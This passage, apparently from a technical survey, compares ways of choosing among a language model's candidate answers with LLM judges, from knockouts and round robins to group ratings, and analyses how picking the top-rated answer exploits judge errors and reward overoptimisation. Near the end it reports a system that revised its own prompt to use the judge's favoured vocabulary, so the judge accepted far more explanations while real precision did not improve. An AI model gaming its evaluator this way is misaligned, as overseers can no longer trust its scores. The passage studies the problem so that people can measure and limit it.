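A knockout takes N − 1 calls because each match removes one candidate. A round robin takes N(N − 1)/2, so 128 candidates need 8,128 calls.

Compute depends on the size of each call as well as the number of calls. A pairwise call contains two answers and a group call contains four, so the judge reads 160 answers over the ten rounds of groups, compared with 16 in pointwise scoring. Published methods also judge each pair many times. Guan and Du ask five aspect judges in both orders, which makes ten calls per match and 150 for a knockout of 16. Kwok and colleagues use three criteria and eight repetitions by default, which makes 24 calls per pair and 1,392 for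 58 pairs.

Order swapping doubles the number of judge calls in any pairwise method. A round robin can avoid the extra calls by showing each candidate first in seven or eight of its 15 comparisons. As with the ring schedule, this works only if the position offset is about the same for every pair. A knockout can't balance positions this way, because a candidate that loses its first match isn't compared again.

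### Round robin and knockout

In a round robin, the judge compares every pair and the system returns the candidate with the most wins. In a knockout, the system pairs off the candidates, keeps the winners and repeats until one is left. With 16 candidates, one wrong verdict takes away only one of a good candidate's 15 possible wins in a round robin, but it eliminates that candidate from a knockout.

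Suppose the judge picks the correct answer in 87.9% of matches between a correct and an incorrect one, as Guan and Du's combined aspect judges did on one chess task. If only one of eight candidates is correct, it has to win three matches in a row, and the chance of that is

0.879³ ≈ 0.68

If two candidates are correct and the bracket is random, the chance that one of them wins rises to about 87%, assuming independent errors. A knockout is therefore least reliable on the hardest problems, where few candidates are correct.

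The chess task was to complete the last move of a game with a legal destination square. GPT-5.2 gave eight answers to each of 300 problems, and Guan and Du tried several formats with the same judges:

| Method | Matches | Accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | none | 57.3% | 0% |
| Pointwise approvals | none | 62.0% | 21% |
| Knockout | 7 | 70.0% | 56% |
| Swiss tournament | 12 | 70.3% | 57% |
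| Double elimination | 14 or 15 | 72.3% | 66% |
| Round robin | 28 | 75.7% | 81% |
| Perfect choice | none | 80.0% | 100% |

The Swiss tournament here pairs candidates with similar win–loss records for three rounds. In double elimination, a candidate goes out after two losses.

The round robin got 17 more problems right than the knockout and closed much more of the gap to perfect choice, but it needed four times as many matches. The choice of bracket does not explain the difference, because five random brackets gave accuracies between 68.7% and 71.3%. Given that difference, Guan and Du are generous to conclude that the knockout captures most of the information in the full set of comparisons.

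The formats between these extremes are harder to rank. When GPT-5.2 had to suggest the best chess move and a chess engine scored its suggestions, the plain knockout did slightly better than double elimination. The order reversed with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Guan and Du report a round robin only for GPT-5.2 on the legal-move task, so the 17-problem advantage comes from one model and one kind of question.

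### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Pairwise verdicts may not be consistent with any ranking. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the three form a preference cycle, and whichever one is chosen has lost to another.

In a knockout, the bracket then decides the result. If A and B meet first, A wins and then loses to C. If B and C meet first, B wins and then loses to A. Whichever candidate sits out the first match wins the tournament. With a fourth candidate D that loses to everyone, the winner is whichever of A, B and C meets D in the first round.

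A round robin does not depend on the draw, but counting wins leaves A, B and C level. Adding up preference probabilities can separate them. If the judge prefers A to B with probability 0.70, B to C with 0.55 and C to A with 0.55, the totals within the cycle are:

- A: 0.70 + 0.45 = 1.15
- B: 0.30 + 0.55 = 0.85
- C: 0.45 + 0.55 = 1.00

A wins because its victory was the clearest. Whether it is the best answer is another matter, since a confident verdict can be wrong.

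Guan and Du checked every set of three candidates for consistency, separately for each aspect. The verdicts were inconsistent in 2.5% to 6.8% of sets for Gemini 2.5 Flash and in 4.3% to 10.8% for GPT-5-mini, which was least consistent when judging how solutions handled edge cases. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. Eight candidates contain 56 sets of three, so about one to six sets would be inconsistent at the measured rates.

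In some of these failures, the judge may have no preference between A and B or between B and C but still prefer A to C, which is inconsistent but not a full cycle. Others may come from picking a winner at random when the judge gives different verdicts in the two presentation orders, which makes cycles likely among candidates of similar quality.

Combining several judges can create a cycle even if each judge is consistent. Suppose one aspect judge ranks the candidates A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. The majority then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. This is known as Condorcet's paradox. Guan and Du measured each aspect separately, so their rates do not show how often the combined vote forms a cycle.

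A cycle does little harm when all its members are correct, and many problems have several correct candidates. This helps explain why redrawing the bracket usually changed accuracy by only a few points. The draw can still matter when the methods have similar accuracy. On problems from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), GPT-5.2's accuracy ranged from 36.6% to 40.9% over five brackets, and pointwise approvals by the same judges also reached 36.6%.

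### What the aspect votes contribute

Guan and Du's aspect-wise knockout gave the best result in 14 of 15 settings (five tasks, each with three models). They compared it with majority voting, a trained reward model and pointwise approvals, where each aspect judge reads one candidate alone and accepts or rejects it. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro on legal chess moves, where voting got 99.0% and the knockout got 98.7%, a difference of one problem. They tested the knockout's lead over pointwise approvals in ten settings, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in seven of them.

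The approvals used the same aspects and the same underlying models, so this part of the experiment isolates the effect of comparing. A further test isolates the effect of the aspects. Guan and Du replaced the five aspect judges with five votes on the plain question of which solution is better, keeping the knockout and the order swapping. For GPT-5.2's answers, the accuracies were:

| Task | Pairwise, plain question | Pointwise, aspects | Pairwise, aspects |
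|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 69.3% | 78.0% | 82.7% |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 31.2% | 36.6% | 39.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (multiple choice) | 11.0% | 12.7% | 15.0% |
| Legal chess moves | 61.7% | 62.0% | 70.0% |

Pairwise judging with a plain question did worse than pointwise judging with aspects in all four rows, and in nine of the ten settings tested across both models. Showing two answers together did not make up for a vague question. The experiment did not test pointwise judging with the plain question, so it cannot show whether comparing answers helps when neither format uses aspects.

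The knockout is more accurate than the approvals, but with eight candidates it takes 70 calls instead of 40. Each pairwise call also contains two solutions, so the knockout processes about 3.5 times as much text when solutions are long. The approvals can all run at once, while the knockout needs three sequential rounds.

Aspects also let a developer change what counts as a win. Guan and Du added a judge for conciseness and gave it three votes. The winning AIME solutions became 13% to 16% shorter, and accuracy on the two mathematics sets fell by at most three problems in any setting.

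### Matching candidates with similar scores

V1, by Singh and colleagues, spends its budget on pairs whose order is still in doubt. The idea comes from Swiss-system chess tournaments, where players meet opponents with similar results and nobody is eliminated:

1. Pair the candidates at random and have the judge rate both members of each pair from 1 to 10.
2. Give every candidate at least two opponents, choosing for each one the available opponent with the closest score so far.
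3. Sort the candidates by score and match each with a close rival among the next eight in the list.
4. Repeat step 3 until the budget runs out, then return the candidate with the highest score.

The score is a win rate in which clear victories count for more. If the judge rates two candidates r and s, the comparison has the weight

w = max(|r − s| / 9, 0.1)

The largest possible difference is 9, so weights run from 0.1 to 1. Let v be 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A candidate's score is then

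score = Σ(w × v) / Σw

Suppose a candidate wins 9 to 3, loses 6 to 7 and ties 8 to 8. The weights are 0.67, 0.11 and 0.10, and the score is

(0.67 × 1 + 0.11 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.5) / (0.67 + 0.11 + 0.10) ≈ 0.82

An ordinary win rate would be 0.50. With the weighting, the narrow loss counts as weak evidence, which makes sense if a one-point difference is mostly noise.

However, the formula ignores the opponent's strength. Suppose X beats a very weak answer 10 to 1, then loses to Y 8 to 9. X scores 1 / 1.11, or 0.90. Y beat X and tied 9 to 9 with another strong candidate, yet it scores only 0.76. Matching candidates with similar scores reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the early, one-sided results stay in the total.

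Position bias may add to it. V1 judges each pair in only one order, and the published pseudocode puts the higher-ranked candidate first in step 3. If the software does the same, a judge that favours the first position will help the leaders stay ahead.

Singh and colleagues had models judge their own answers. On CodeContests, a set of 165 programming tasks, GPT-OSS-20B wrote 16 candidates per problem. It solved 73.3% of the problems when V1 chose among them and 66.1% when pointwise scores did, a difference of 12 problems. A small Qwen3 model solved 46.1% with V1 and 39.4% with pointwise scores. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches per issue and judged them without running any code. Pairwise selection resolved 33.3% of the issues, pointwise selection 28.3%, and taking the first patch 26.3%.

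Tied scores probably account for much of the pointwise result. In the programming problem described earlier, where 12 of 16 candidates scored 10 out of 10, the program that V1 selected had a weighted win rate of 0.92. In all five SWE-bench examples that Singh and colleagues print, the pointwise ranking lists the patches mostly in index order, as it would if many had tied and the software had kept their original order.

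Comparison also led to mistakes that pointwise scoring avoided. One task was to fix an error that occurred when combining two kinds of database query in Django, a web framework. Pointwise scoring selected a short, correct patch, while V1 selected a longer one that changed two files and broke something else. Singh and colleagues suggest that the more complicated patch seemed more thorough next to the simple one.

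In these tests, V1 could use up to three calls per candidate while pointwise scoring used one, so part of the gain may come from the extra calls. Singh and colleagues therefore also compared the methods at 64 calls each, including the calls that wrote the answers. Pointwise scoring used 32 candidates with one score each, and V1 used 16 candidates and 48 comparisons. With the small Qwen3 model, average accuracy on the programming sets was about 33% for pointwise scoring and 45% for V1. The comparison is still not quite even, because the pointwise judge could have scored 16 candidates three times each.

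Kwok and colleagues ran both methods themselves and found a smaller advantage on SWE-bench Lite, 31.0% against 29.7%. The advantage was large on HMMT, 73.3% against 63.5%.

### Comparing everyone with a few leaders

The pivot tournament by Kwok and colleagues starts with the ring described earlier. The k candidates with the best averages become pivots. The judge compares every other candidate with each pivot, and the pivots with one another. The number of pairs is

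N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2

For 16 candidates and three pivots, this gives 16 + 39 + 3 = 58 comparisons. The algorithm skips pairs it already compared in the ring, so the actual number is between 52 and 54.

The winner is the candidate with the highest average preference probability. Averaging corrects for the fact that pivots play more matches, but not for whom they play. Suppose 4 of 16 candidates are equally strong and the other 12 equally weak. The judge prefers a strong candidate to a weak one with probability 0.7 and is undecided between equals. If one of the strong candidates, X, happens to sit between two others in the ring, its average is 0.5 and the other three become pivots. Each pivot then meets all 12 weak candidates and finishes with

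(3 × 0.5 + 12 × 0.7) / 15 = 0.66

X is compared only with the pivots and finishes with a score of 0.50. It could not win, even though it was as good as the winner. Using more pivots reduces this risk, and if every candidate is a pivot, the method becomes a round robin.

The main results Kwok and colleagues report on Terminal-Bench 2 and SWE-Bench Verified say little about the pivots, because those pools had only five and three candidates. Three candidates have three pairs, all of which the ring already covers. A better test used 20 attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2:

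| Method | Pairs judged | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 0 | 52.6% |
| V1, one comparison per candidate | 1,400 | 64.6% |
| V1, three per candidate | 4,200 | 65.6% |
| V1, seven per candidate | 9,800 | 65.5% |
| One pivot | 2,570 | 65.8% |
| Three pivots | 4,723 | 66.2% |
| Nine pivots | 9,630 | 67.1% |
| Round robin | 13,111 | 67.4% |

The totals fit about 70 tasks, not 89, since 1,400 is 70 times 20. Kwok and colleagues probably skipped tasks where all the attempts succeeded or all failed, because choosing between attempts could not change the result.

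The first 1,400 comparisons produced 81% of the round robin's gain over a single attempt. One pivot produced 89% with about a fifth of the round robin's comparisons, and further comparisons added little. One task equals 1.1 percentage points, so three pivots lead V1 by only about half a task at a similar budget. The steady rise from one pivot to nine is better evidence for the method than any single gap. V1 stopped improving well before its largest budget.

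### Rating random groups of four

Buvanesh and colleagues replace the tournament with repeated group ratings. Their method, SCORPIO, shuffles the N candidates, splits them into groups of K and has the judge rate every candidate in a group from 1 to 10 in one call. It repeats this for M rounds, reshuffling each time, and returns the candidate with the highest average rating. This takes M × N / K calls, which can all run at once because none depends on the result of another.

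A candidate's rating can depend on the other candidates in the prompt. A decent answer may get an 8 beside three poor ones and a 5 beside three excellent ones. Reshuffling the groups varies which candidates are rated together, so the effect shrinks as the number of rounds grows. It also moves candidates to different positions in the prompt. Full order swapping would require 24 judgments for each group of four answers, one for each possible order.

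Groups cover many pairs cheaply. With 16 candidates in groups of four, any two candidates share a group with probability 3/15, or 0.2, in each round. After four rounds, which take 16 calls, the expected share of pairs that the judge has seen together is

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59

That is about 71 of the 120 pairs, while 16 pairwise calls cover at most 16. Larger groups can increase the bias, so Buvanesh and colleagues chose groups of four.

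The SCORPIO experiments used pools of 128 candidates, with GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B judging their own answers to mathematics problems, puzzles and programming tasks. The pointwise judge rated candidates repeatedly. Cost was measured in dollars for all tokens read and written, which is fairer than counting calls. On mathematics and puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 percentage points above that of the better of V1 and pointwise scoring, and it matched that method's best accuracy at 17% to 41% lower cost. On the LiveCodeBench programming tasks, all three methods reached about the same accuracy.

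The programming result tempers V1's large advantage over pointwise scoring. When the pointwise judge could average several ratings, its best accuracy on these tasks was similar to V1's. Singh and colleagues had used the same benchmark and one of the same models, but with smaller pools and a single score per candidate.

SCORPIO also beat the pivot tournament by 8 points on HMMT and matched it on LiveCodeBench at two-thirds of the cost. Buvanesh and colleagues ran the pivot tournament with one criterion and at most two evaluations per pair, compared with the 24 that Kwok and colleagues use by default. The result favours groups on a small budget but does not show what happens on a large one.

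No method came close to perfect choice. Averaged over the six combinations of model and task, SCORPIO's accuracy levelled off 14.3 points below pass@128.

### Similar or random opponents?

Singh and colleagues (V1) argue that comparisons between near-equal candidates are the most informative, but Buvanesh and colleagues (SCORPIO) find that the ranking settles faster when candidates are paired at random.

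The Bradley–Terry model supports both statements. Let d be the difference in strength between two candidates and p the probability that the judge prefers the stronger one:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

When d changes slightly, p changes at the rate p(1 − p). The variance of a single verdict is also p(1 − p). The information that one verdict gives about d is the square of the rate divided by the variance:

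information = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)

This quantity is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 for a match that the stronger candidate wins 90% of the time, so the even match is almost three times as informative about the size of the difference. The same quantity measures how much the verdict varies, so the even match also has the least repeatable verdict. A schedule full of even matches gathers more information per call about small differences, but its individual results change more from one run to the next.

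The model assumes that the judge's preferences follow true quality apart from random noise, so it leaves out the consistent mistakes that repetition entrenches.

The two papers also measured different things. Singh and colleagues counted how often the final choice was correct, using GPT-OSS-20B on 131 LiveCodeBench problems with 16 candidates and 48 comparisons per problem. Comparing candidates with similar scores led to a correct choice on 100 problems (76.3%), and comparing random pairs did so on 95 (72.5%). They report no confidence interval. If the two methods had different outcomes on 15 problems, the split would be 10 to 5, and 15 flips of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time.

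Buvanesh and colleagues measured ranking error over all correct–incorrect pairs. To remove the effect of group size, they compared V1 with random groups of two. Variance fell faster with random pairing on both HMMT and LiveCodeBench. Random pairing had lower squared bias than V1 on HMMT but higher squared bias on LiveCodeBench. At larger budgets, its total ranking error was similar to V1's or lower.

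On the one benchmark both papers used, with the same model, V1's pairing had an advantage in bias. Singh and colleagues' result is consistent with this, but it may not carry over to mathematics. Ranking error also counts every misplaced pair, including those near the bottom of the list, while selection depends only on which answer comes first, so a method can have a lower ranking error and still return a wrong answer more often.

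The test with groups of two may have changed the scoring rule as well as how opponents were chosen. As published, SCORPIO averages the ratings, whereas V1 turns them into a weighted win rate. Some of the difference in variance could come from using a win rate, which can jump from 0 to 1 when two ratings move by one point each. Separating the effects would require testing both ways of choosing opponents with the same scoring rule, on enough problems that five correct answers would not decide the outcome.

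## How picking the top-rated answer selects the judge's errors

A best-of-N system returns the highest-rated candidate, however it collects the ratings. This favours candidates the judge has overrated, so even a judge whose errors average zero will tend to have overrated the answer it picks.

### What the winner's score contains

Write each candidate's score as

score = quality + error

and suppose the two parts are independent and normally distributed. Quality has mean m and standard deviation q, while the error has mean zero and standard deviation e. The scores then have a standard deviation of s = √(q² + e²). Let M again be the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, which is about 1.03 for N = 4 and 1.77 for N = 16. The winner's expected score is m + M × s.

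A candidate that scores x points above average is, on average, x × q²/s² points better than average. The other x × e²/s² points are error. For the winner, x averages M × s, so

expected quality of the winner = m + M × q²/s

expected error of the winner = M × e²/s

Suppose the candidates' average quality is 70 points, with q = 6 and e = 8, so that s = 10:

| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality | Overstatement |
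|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 80.3 | 73.7 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 87.7 | 76.4 | 11.3 |
| 100 | 95.1 | 79.0 | 16.0 |

With 16 candidates, the winner appears almost 18 points better than a random answer but is really about 6 points better. The judge scores no more generously than it did with one candidate, so the whole overstatement comes from taking the maximum.

A developer who knows q and e can correct the reported score by keeping only 36% of its distance from the average (q²/s² = 0.36). The corrected score estimates quality accurately on average, but the correction, like any strictly increasing recalibration, doesn't change which answer is chosen.

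The overstatement makes the score misleading, but quality still rises with N in this model. Recovery stays at 60%, which is the within-prompt correlation.

### Rare answers that the judge overrates

That reassuring result depends on expected quality rising with the score all the way to the top. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a small example where it does not. A generator can produce only five outputs:

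| Output | Probability | True quality | Judge A's score | Judge B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Judge A scores the three common outputs almost correctly. It overrates d and e, which together make up 4% of draws.

The chance that best-of-N returns any given output follows from the probabilities. Under judge A, it returns c if no candidate scores above c and at least one candidate is c. All N candidates are a, b or c with probability 0.96^N, and all are a or b with probability 0.80^N, so the chance of returning c is 0.96^N − 0.80^N. Doing the same for the other outputs gives:

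| Candidates | Average score from judge A | Average true quality | Returns c | Returns d or e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 16% | 4% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 44% | 15% |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 55% | 28% |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 49% | 48% |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 7% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0% | 100% |

With up to eight candidates, selection mostly replaces bad outputs with c. Beyond eight, it increasingly replaces c with d and e. From 87 candidates on, the user would be better off with a single random draw, even though the average score keeps rising.

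Judge A would look excellent on ordinary checks, even though its recovery falls from 88% with four candidates to 76% with eight and −35% with 1,000. Its scores have a correlation of 0.93 with true quality over random draws, and it misranks fewer than 4% of random pairs. A sample of 100 outputs has a 61% chance of not containing e. Under the normal model, a correlation of 0.93 would mean 93% recovery at any N.

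Judge B makes its big mistake on the most common output, so average true quality drops quickly, from 0.31 to 0.18 with two candidates and to 0.05 with four. The mistake is at least easy to find, because it appears in half of all draws.

Khalaf and colleagues describe four possible patterns, assuming that no two answers have the same score. The pattern depends on whether expected quality rises or falls with the score at the bottom and at the top of the range:

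| At the bottom | At the top | As N grows, true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Improves steadily |
| Rises | Falls | Improves, then declines |
| Falls | Rises | Declines, then improves |
| Falls | Falls | Declines from the start |

True quality can have both a peak and a trough as N increases, contrary to their theorem, which allows at most one of these for any bounded measure of quality. Suppose quality is 0 for answers scored below the 50th percentile, 1 from the 50th to the 90th, 0 from the 90th to the 99.9th, and 1 above that. The selected answer's average quality is then 0.40 with one candidate, 0.61 with three, 0.05 with 50 and 0.99 with 5,000. The theorem holds if expected quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. A developer who finds a peak by testing a few values of N cannot be sure it is the only one.

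### Selection pressure as distance from the generator

Researchers usually measure selection pressure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the returned answers have moved from what the generator normally writes. It is the average, over returned answers, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability after selection and its probability before.

If no scores tie and no answer appears twice, the result depends only on N. Let u be an answer's percentile in the judge's ranking, from 0 to 1. Before selection, every percentile is equally likely, with density 1. The winner's percentile has density N × u^(N−1), because the other N − 1 candidates must all rank lower. The log ratio is therefore log N + (N − 1) × log u. For the winner, log u averages −1/N, which gives

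divergence = log N − (N − 1)/N

This is 0.64 for four candidates, 1.84 for 16 and 5.91 for 1,000.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers have treated it as exact. It is close when every possible answer is so unlikely that N draws rarely contain a repeat, as with long texts, but it can be far off for short answers. If a model answers yes or no with equal probability, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

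The formula also does not depend on the judge. With eight candidates, it gives a divergence of 1.20 for both of Wahi's judges, but average true quality is 0.68 under judge A and 0.003 under judge B. Wahi derives that a judge's average overestimate can grow by at most the width of its error range times √(divergence / 2). Judge A's errors run from −0.10 to 0.90, so with eight candidates the limit is 0.78, while the actual increase is 0.10. Such a limit is too loose to help much in choosing N, and it does not guarantee any improvement in quality.

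The divergence became standard partly through Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model is a model trained to score answers, usually from people's choices between pairs. In these experiments, a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement, and smaller models learned from its preferences. With d for the square root of the divergence, they found that the gold reward under best-of-N followed

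gain = d × (α − β × d)

which rises, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. The coefficients α and β changed smoothly with the size of the trained reward model, so the researchers could predict the peak.

The early part of the curve matches the normal model. For large N, the expected maximum M is roughly √(2 log N) and the divergence is roughly log N, so the winner's quality rises with the square root of the divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the effect of training data. In their model, where the quality of each answer is an independent normal draw, the gain grows roughly as

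√(min(log C, K))

where C is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the allowed divergence. Once K passes log C, more selection pressure cannot add much. The law fitted their experiments closely, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99. Those experiments used trained reward models, and a general-purpose language model acting as judge has no known C to put into the formula.

### What a small average error can guarantee

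*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) works out what best-of-N guarantees when a developer knows only that the judge's scores are close to true quality on ordinary answers. For a single prompt, with score and true quality both ranging from 0 to a maximum R, it defines ε² as the average squared difference between the two over the generator's answers.

The returned answer is compared with what a better model, the comparator, would write. Coverage, C, measures how hard the comparator's answers are to find among the generator's. It is the ratio of an answer's probability under the comparator to its probability under the generator, averaged over the comparator's answers. If a tenth of the generator's answers are correct, and the comparator writes only those answers in the same relative proportions, each is ten times as likely under the comparator, so C is 10.

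Provided N is larger than about C × log(R/ε), the expected shortfall from the comparator is at most a constant times

R × C × log(R/ε) / N + √N × ε

The first term falls with N because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second comes from selecting the judge's errors. Best-of-N returns any given answer with at most N times its original probability, so the judge's average squared error on the returned answer is at most N × ε², and the average size of its error is at most √N × ε.

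With the best N, the shortfall is at most proportional to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N cannot do better in the worst case, while the best possible method achieves a shortfall proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, the two shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001 before constants. They also prove that for large N, the shortfall does grow like √N × ε in some cases.

These worst cases put the judge's errors on rare answers, as in Wahi's first example. They do not show that a particular judge will fail, and one with independent normal errors never would. Best-of-N also reaches the better rate if the ratio of the comparator's probability to the generator's is never much larger than its average. This holds when answers are simply right or wrong and the comparator is the generator restricted to correct answers.

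### Softer ways to choose

The remedies all make the choice less greedy, so that drawing more candidates doesn't automatically mean trusting the highest score more.

Khalaf and colleagues study soft best-of-N, which draws N candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. With λ = 10, a candidate that scores 0.9 is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one that scores 0.8. Khalaf and colleagues also propose choosing the number of candidates at random, by adding one to a draw from a Poisson distribution. This gives finer control over the selection pressure with a single setting, but quality still falls if the average number of candidates is too high.

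Huang and colleagues propose weights that grow linearly with the score:

weight = max(0, (score − cutoff) / β)

The system first uses a sample of candidates to find the cutoff at which the average weight is 1. It then goes through the candidates, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first it accepts. A larger β makes the choice more cautious. With the right β, the method achieves the best possible guarantee, and for any fixed β the guarantee does not weaken as N grows.

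*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes a third rule, in which the system picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of candidates, such as the top fifth.

Wahi's judge A can show how these rules behave. The last three rows assume an unlimited number of candidates:

| Rule | Good setting | Average true quality | Greedy setting | Average true quality |
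|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N = 8 | 0.68 | N = 1,000 | 0.10 |
| Exponential weights | λ = 6 | 0.67 | λ = 20 | 0.40 |
| Linear weights | β = 0.075 | 0.76 | β = 0.001 | 0.26 |
| Random choice from the top | top 20% | 0.79 | top 4% | 0.36 |

The top-fifth rule does best because c, d and e happen to make up exactly 20% of draws, so the rules may rank differently in other cases. In those cases too, someone must choose a setting for each rule, and a greedy setting brings the bad answers back. Softer selection makes a large N safe only after the developer has found out how far to trust high scores.

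Finding that out requires reference labels. HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method, uses judge scores and true-quality labels for a sample of answers to find the setting at which slightly more pressure would neither raise nor lower true quality. For soft best-of-N, true quality and judge score have zero covariance among the returned answers at this setting. In a simulation where they reversed the scores of only the top 5% of answers, a well-chosen λ raised true quality by about 10% over ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50. HedgeTune relies on true quality having a single peak, so it could settle on the wrong peak in cases like the counterexample above.

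The experiments by Huang and colleagues show less benefit from linear weights than their theory might suggest. Phi-3-Mini, a small model, wrote answers to school mathematics problems, and a reward model chose among 8,192 of them. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single attempt, while linear weights raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and linear weights raised it by 12.4%. Many differences across their tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured linear weights, because the researchers used the best β but left N at 8,192.

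### Is best-of-N optimal or not?

Sriraman and Block reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-N by changing both the goal and the measure of the judge's error. The goal is the win rate, which is how often the returned answer is truly better than a fresh answer from the generator, with ties counting half. The judge's error, δ, is how often it disagrees with true quality about which of two ordinary answers is better. They argue that this measure suits judges and reward models better than squared error, because doubling every score changes the squared error but not which answer is chosen.

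Their bound on the shortfall in win rate, up to a constant, is

N × δ × log(1/δ) + the comparator's excess at N / log(1/δ)

The excess at level L is the part of the comparator's probability that exceeds L times the generator's, which is hard to reach with about L draws. A proof also shows that no method using the same samples and scores can have a much better guarantee, so best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. It can still over-optimise, because the first term of the bound grows with N. Choosing at random from a fixed top fraction of the answers removes that dependence.

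This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, because the win rate ignores how much better or worse an answer is. Under judge A, the win rate peaks near 77% with eight candidates and falls to 50% with 1,000. That matches a random draw, because output e still beats a, which makes up half of all draws. But average quality has fallen to a third of its starting value, so heavy selection does harm that the win rate doesn't show.

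Sriraman and Block consider the win rate the more natural goal when people only compare answers, which is reasonable for everyday chatbot replies. But the win rate is a poor guide where a few answers could be disastrous, such as commands that delete files. Sriraman and Block also show that a small pairwise error cannot guarantee a small loss in average quality. In both papers, best-of-N needs a well-chosen N, and the right N depends on the judge's errors.

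### Selecting again and again

Best-of-N selection ends after one choice, but some systems keep the winner and build on it, so one lucky score can affect everything that follows. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model proposes four new versions, the system tests them on a small set of questions, and the best replaces the current version if it scores higher. The small test set acts as the noisy judge. The best version's gain is overstated by the amount given by the formula above, plus any error that all four versions share.

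Noise alone can make such a loop go backwards. Suppose every rewrite lowers accuracy by 1 point and each measured gain has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points. With four proposals, the chance that at least one looks like an improvement is

1 − 0.579⁴ ≈ 0.89

where 0.579 is the chance that one rewrite's error stays below 1 point. If the system draws new test questions each time, accuracy falls by about 18 points over 20 rounds, while every accepted change reports a gain. With one proposal per round, the loss would be about 8 points. Trying more rewrites makes things worse because none of them is any good and the extra attempts only add chances for luck.

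Real loops deteriorated less than this. Hu and Tang ran a pre-registered study with small Qwen models, reusing the same test questions in every round. The final version's score on those questions was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on 600 separate questions when the loop used 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above when it used 256. On a task about bank customers' queries, the score rose 12.5 points in loops with 16 questions, but accuracy ended 0.6 points below where it started, a difference small enough to be chance. On a question-classification task, accuracy did rise, by 14 points with 16 questions and 24 with 256 for the smallest model.

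Reusing the questions may have limited the damage. A version that got a lucky score is hard to beat on the same questions, so the loop accepts fewer later changes, including some good ones. Hu and Tang tried stricter rules, such as requiring the winner to beat the current version on a second set of questions. None of these rules reliably beat keeping the highest-scoring version over a whole run.

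Testing the first and latest versions on 64 unused questions worked better. It removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. This works because the questions have known answers, so luck on one set does not carry over to the next.

When a language model does the scoring, testing on new questions can show that a high score was luck, but not that the judge makes the same mistake on every question. For example, Wahi reports that when a system revised its own prompt, one revision raised the share of explanations the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

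## Which judging format is easier to game

Switching from pointwise scores to pairwise comparisons does not by itself protect best-of-N selection from a judge's mistakes. If the judge overrates a confident tone by the same amount in both formats, the same overrated answer wins in both. One format can be easier to game only if showing the judge two answers together changes the noise in its judgments, the number of ties, or the features that sway it.

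### When both formats pick the same winner

In the Bradley–Terry model, the candidate with the highest latent score also has the highest average win rate, which is its chance of winning averaged over its N − 1 opponents. Candidate i's latent score, s_i, is its strength in the model and reflects everything that sways the judge, including errors. The chance of winning a comparison rises with the difference between the two candidates' scores. If s_i > s_k, then i is more likely than k to beat any third candidate j, because s_i − s_j is larger than s_k − s_j. Candidate i is also more likely than not to beat k, so i has the higher average win rate.

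Here are the scores from the earlier example in which the judge overrated the third candidate, with 10 points of score equal to one unit of latent score:

| Candidate | True quality | Judge score | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 85 | 66% |
| Second | 0.70 | 72 | 30% |
| Third | 0.69 | 90 | 79% |
| Fourth | 0.68 | 70 | 25% |

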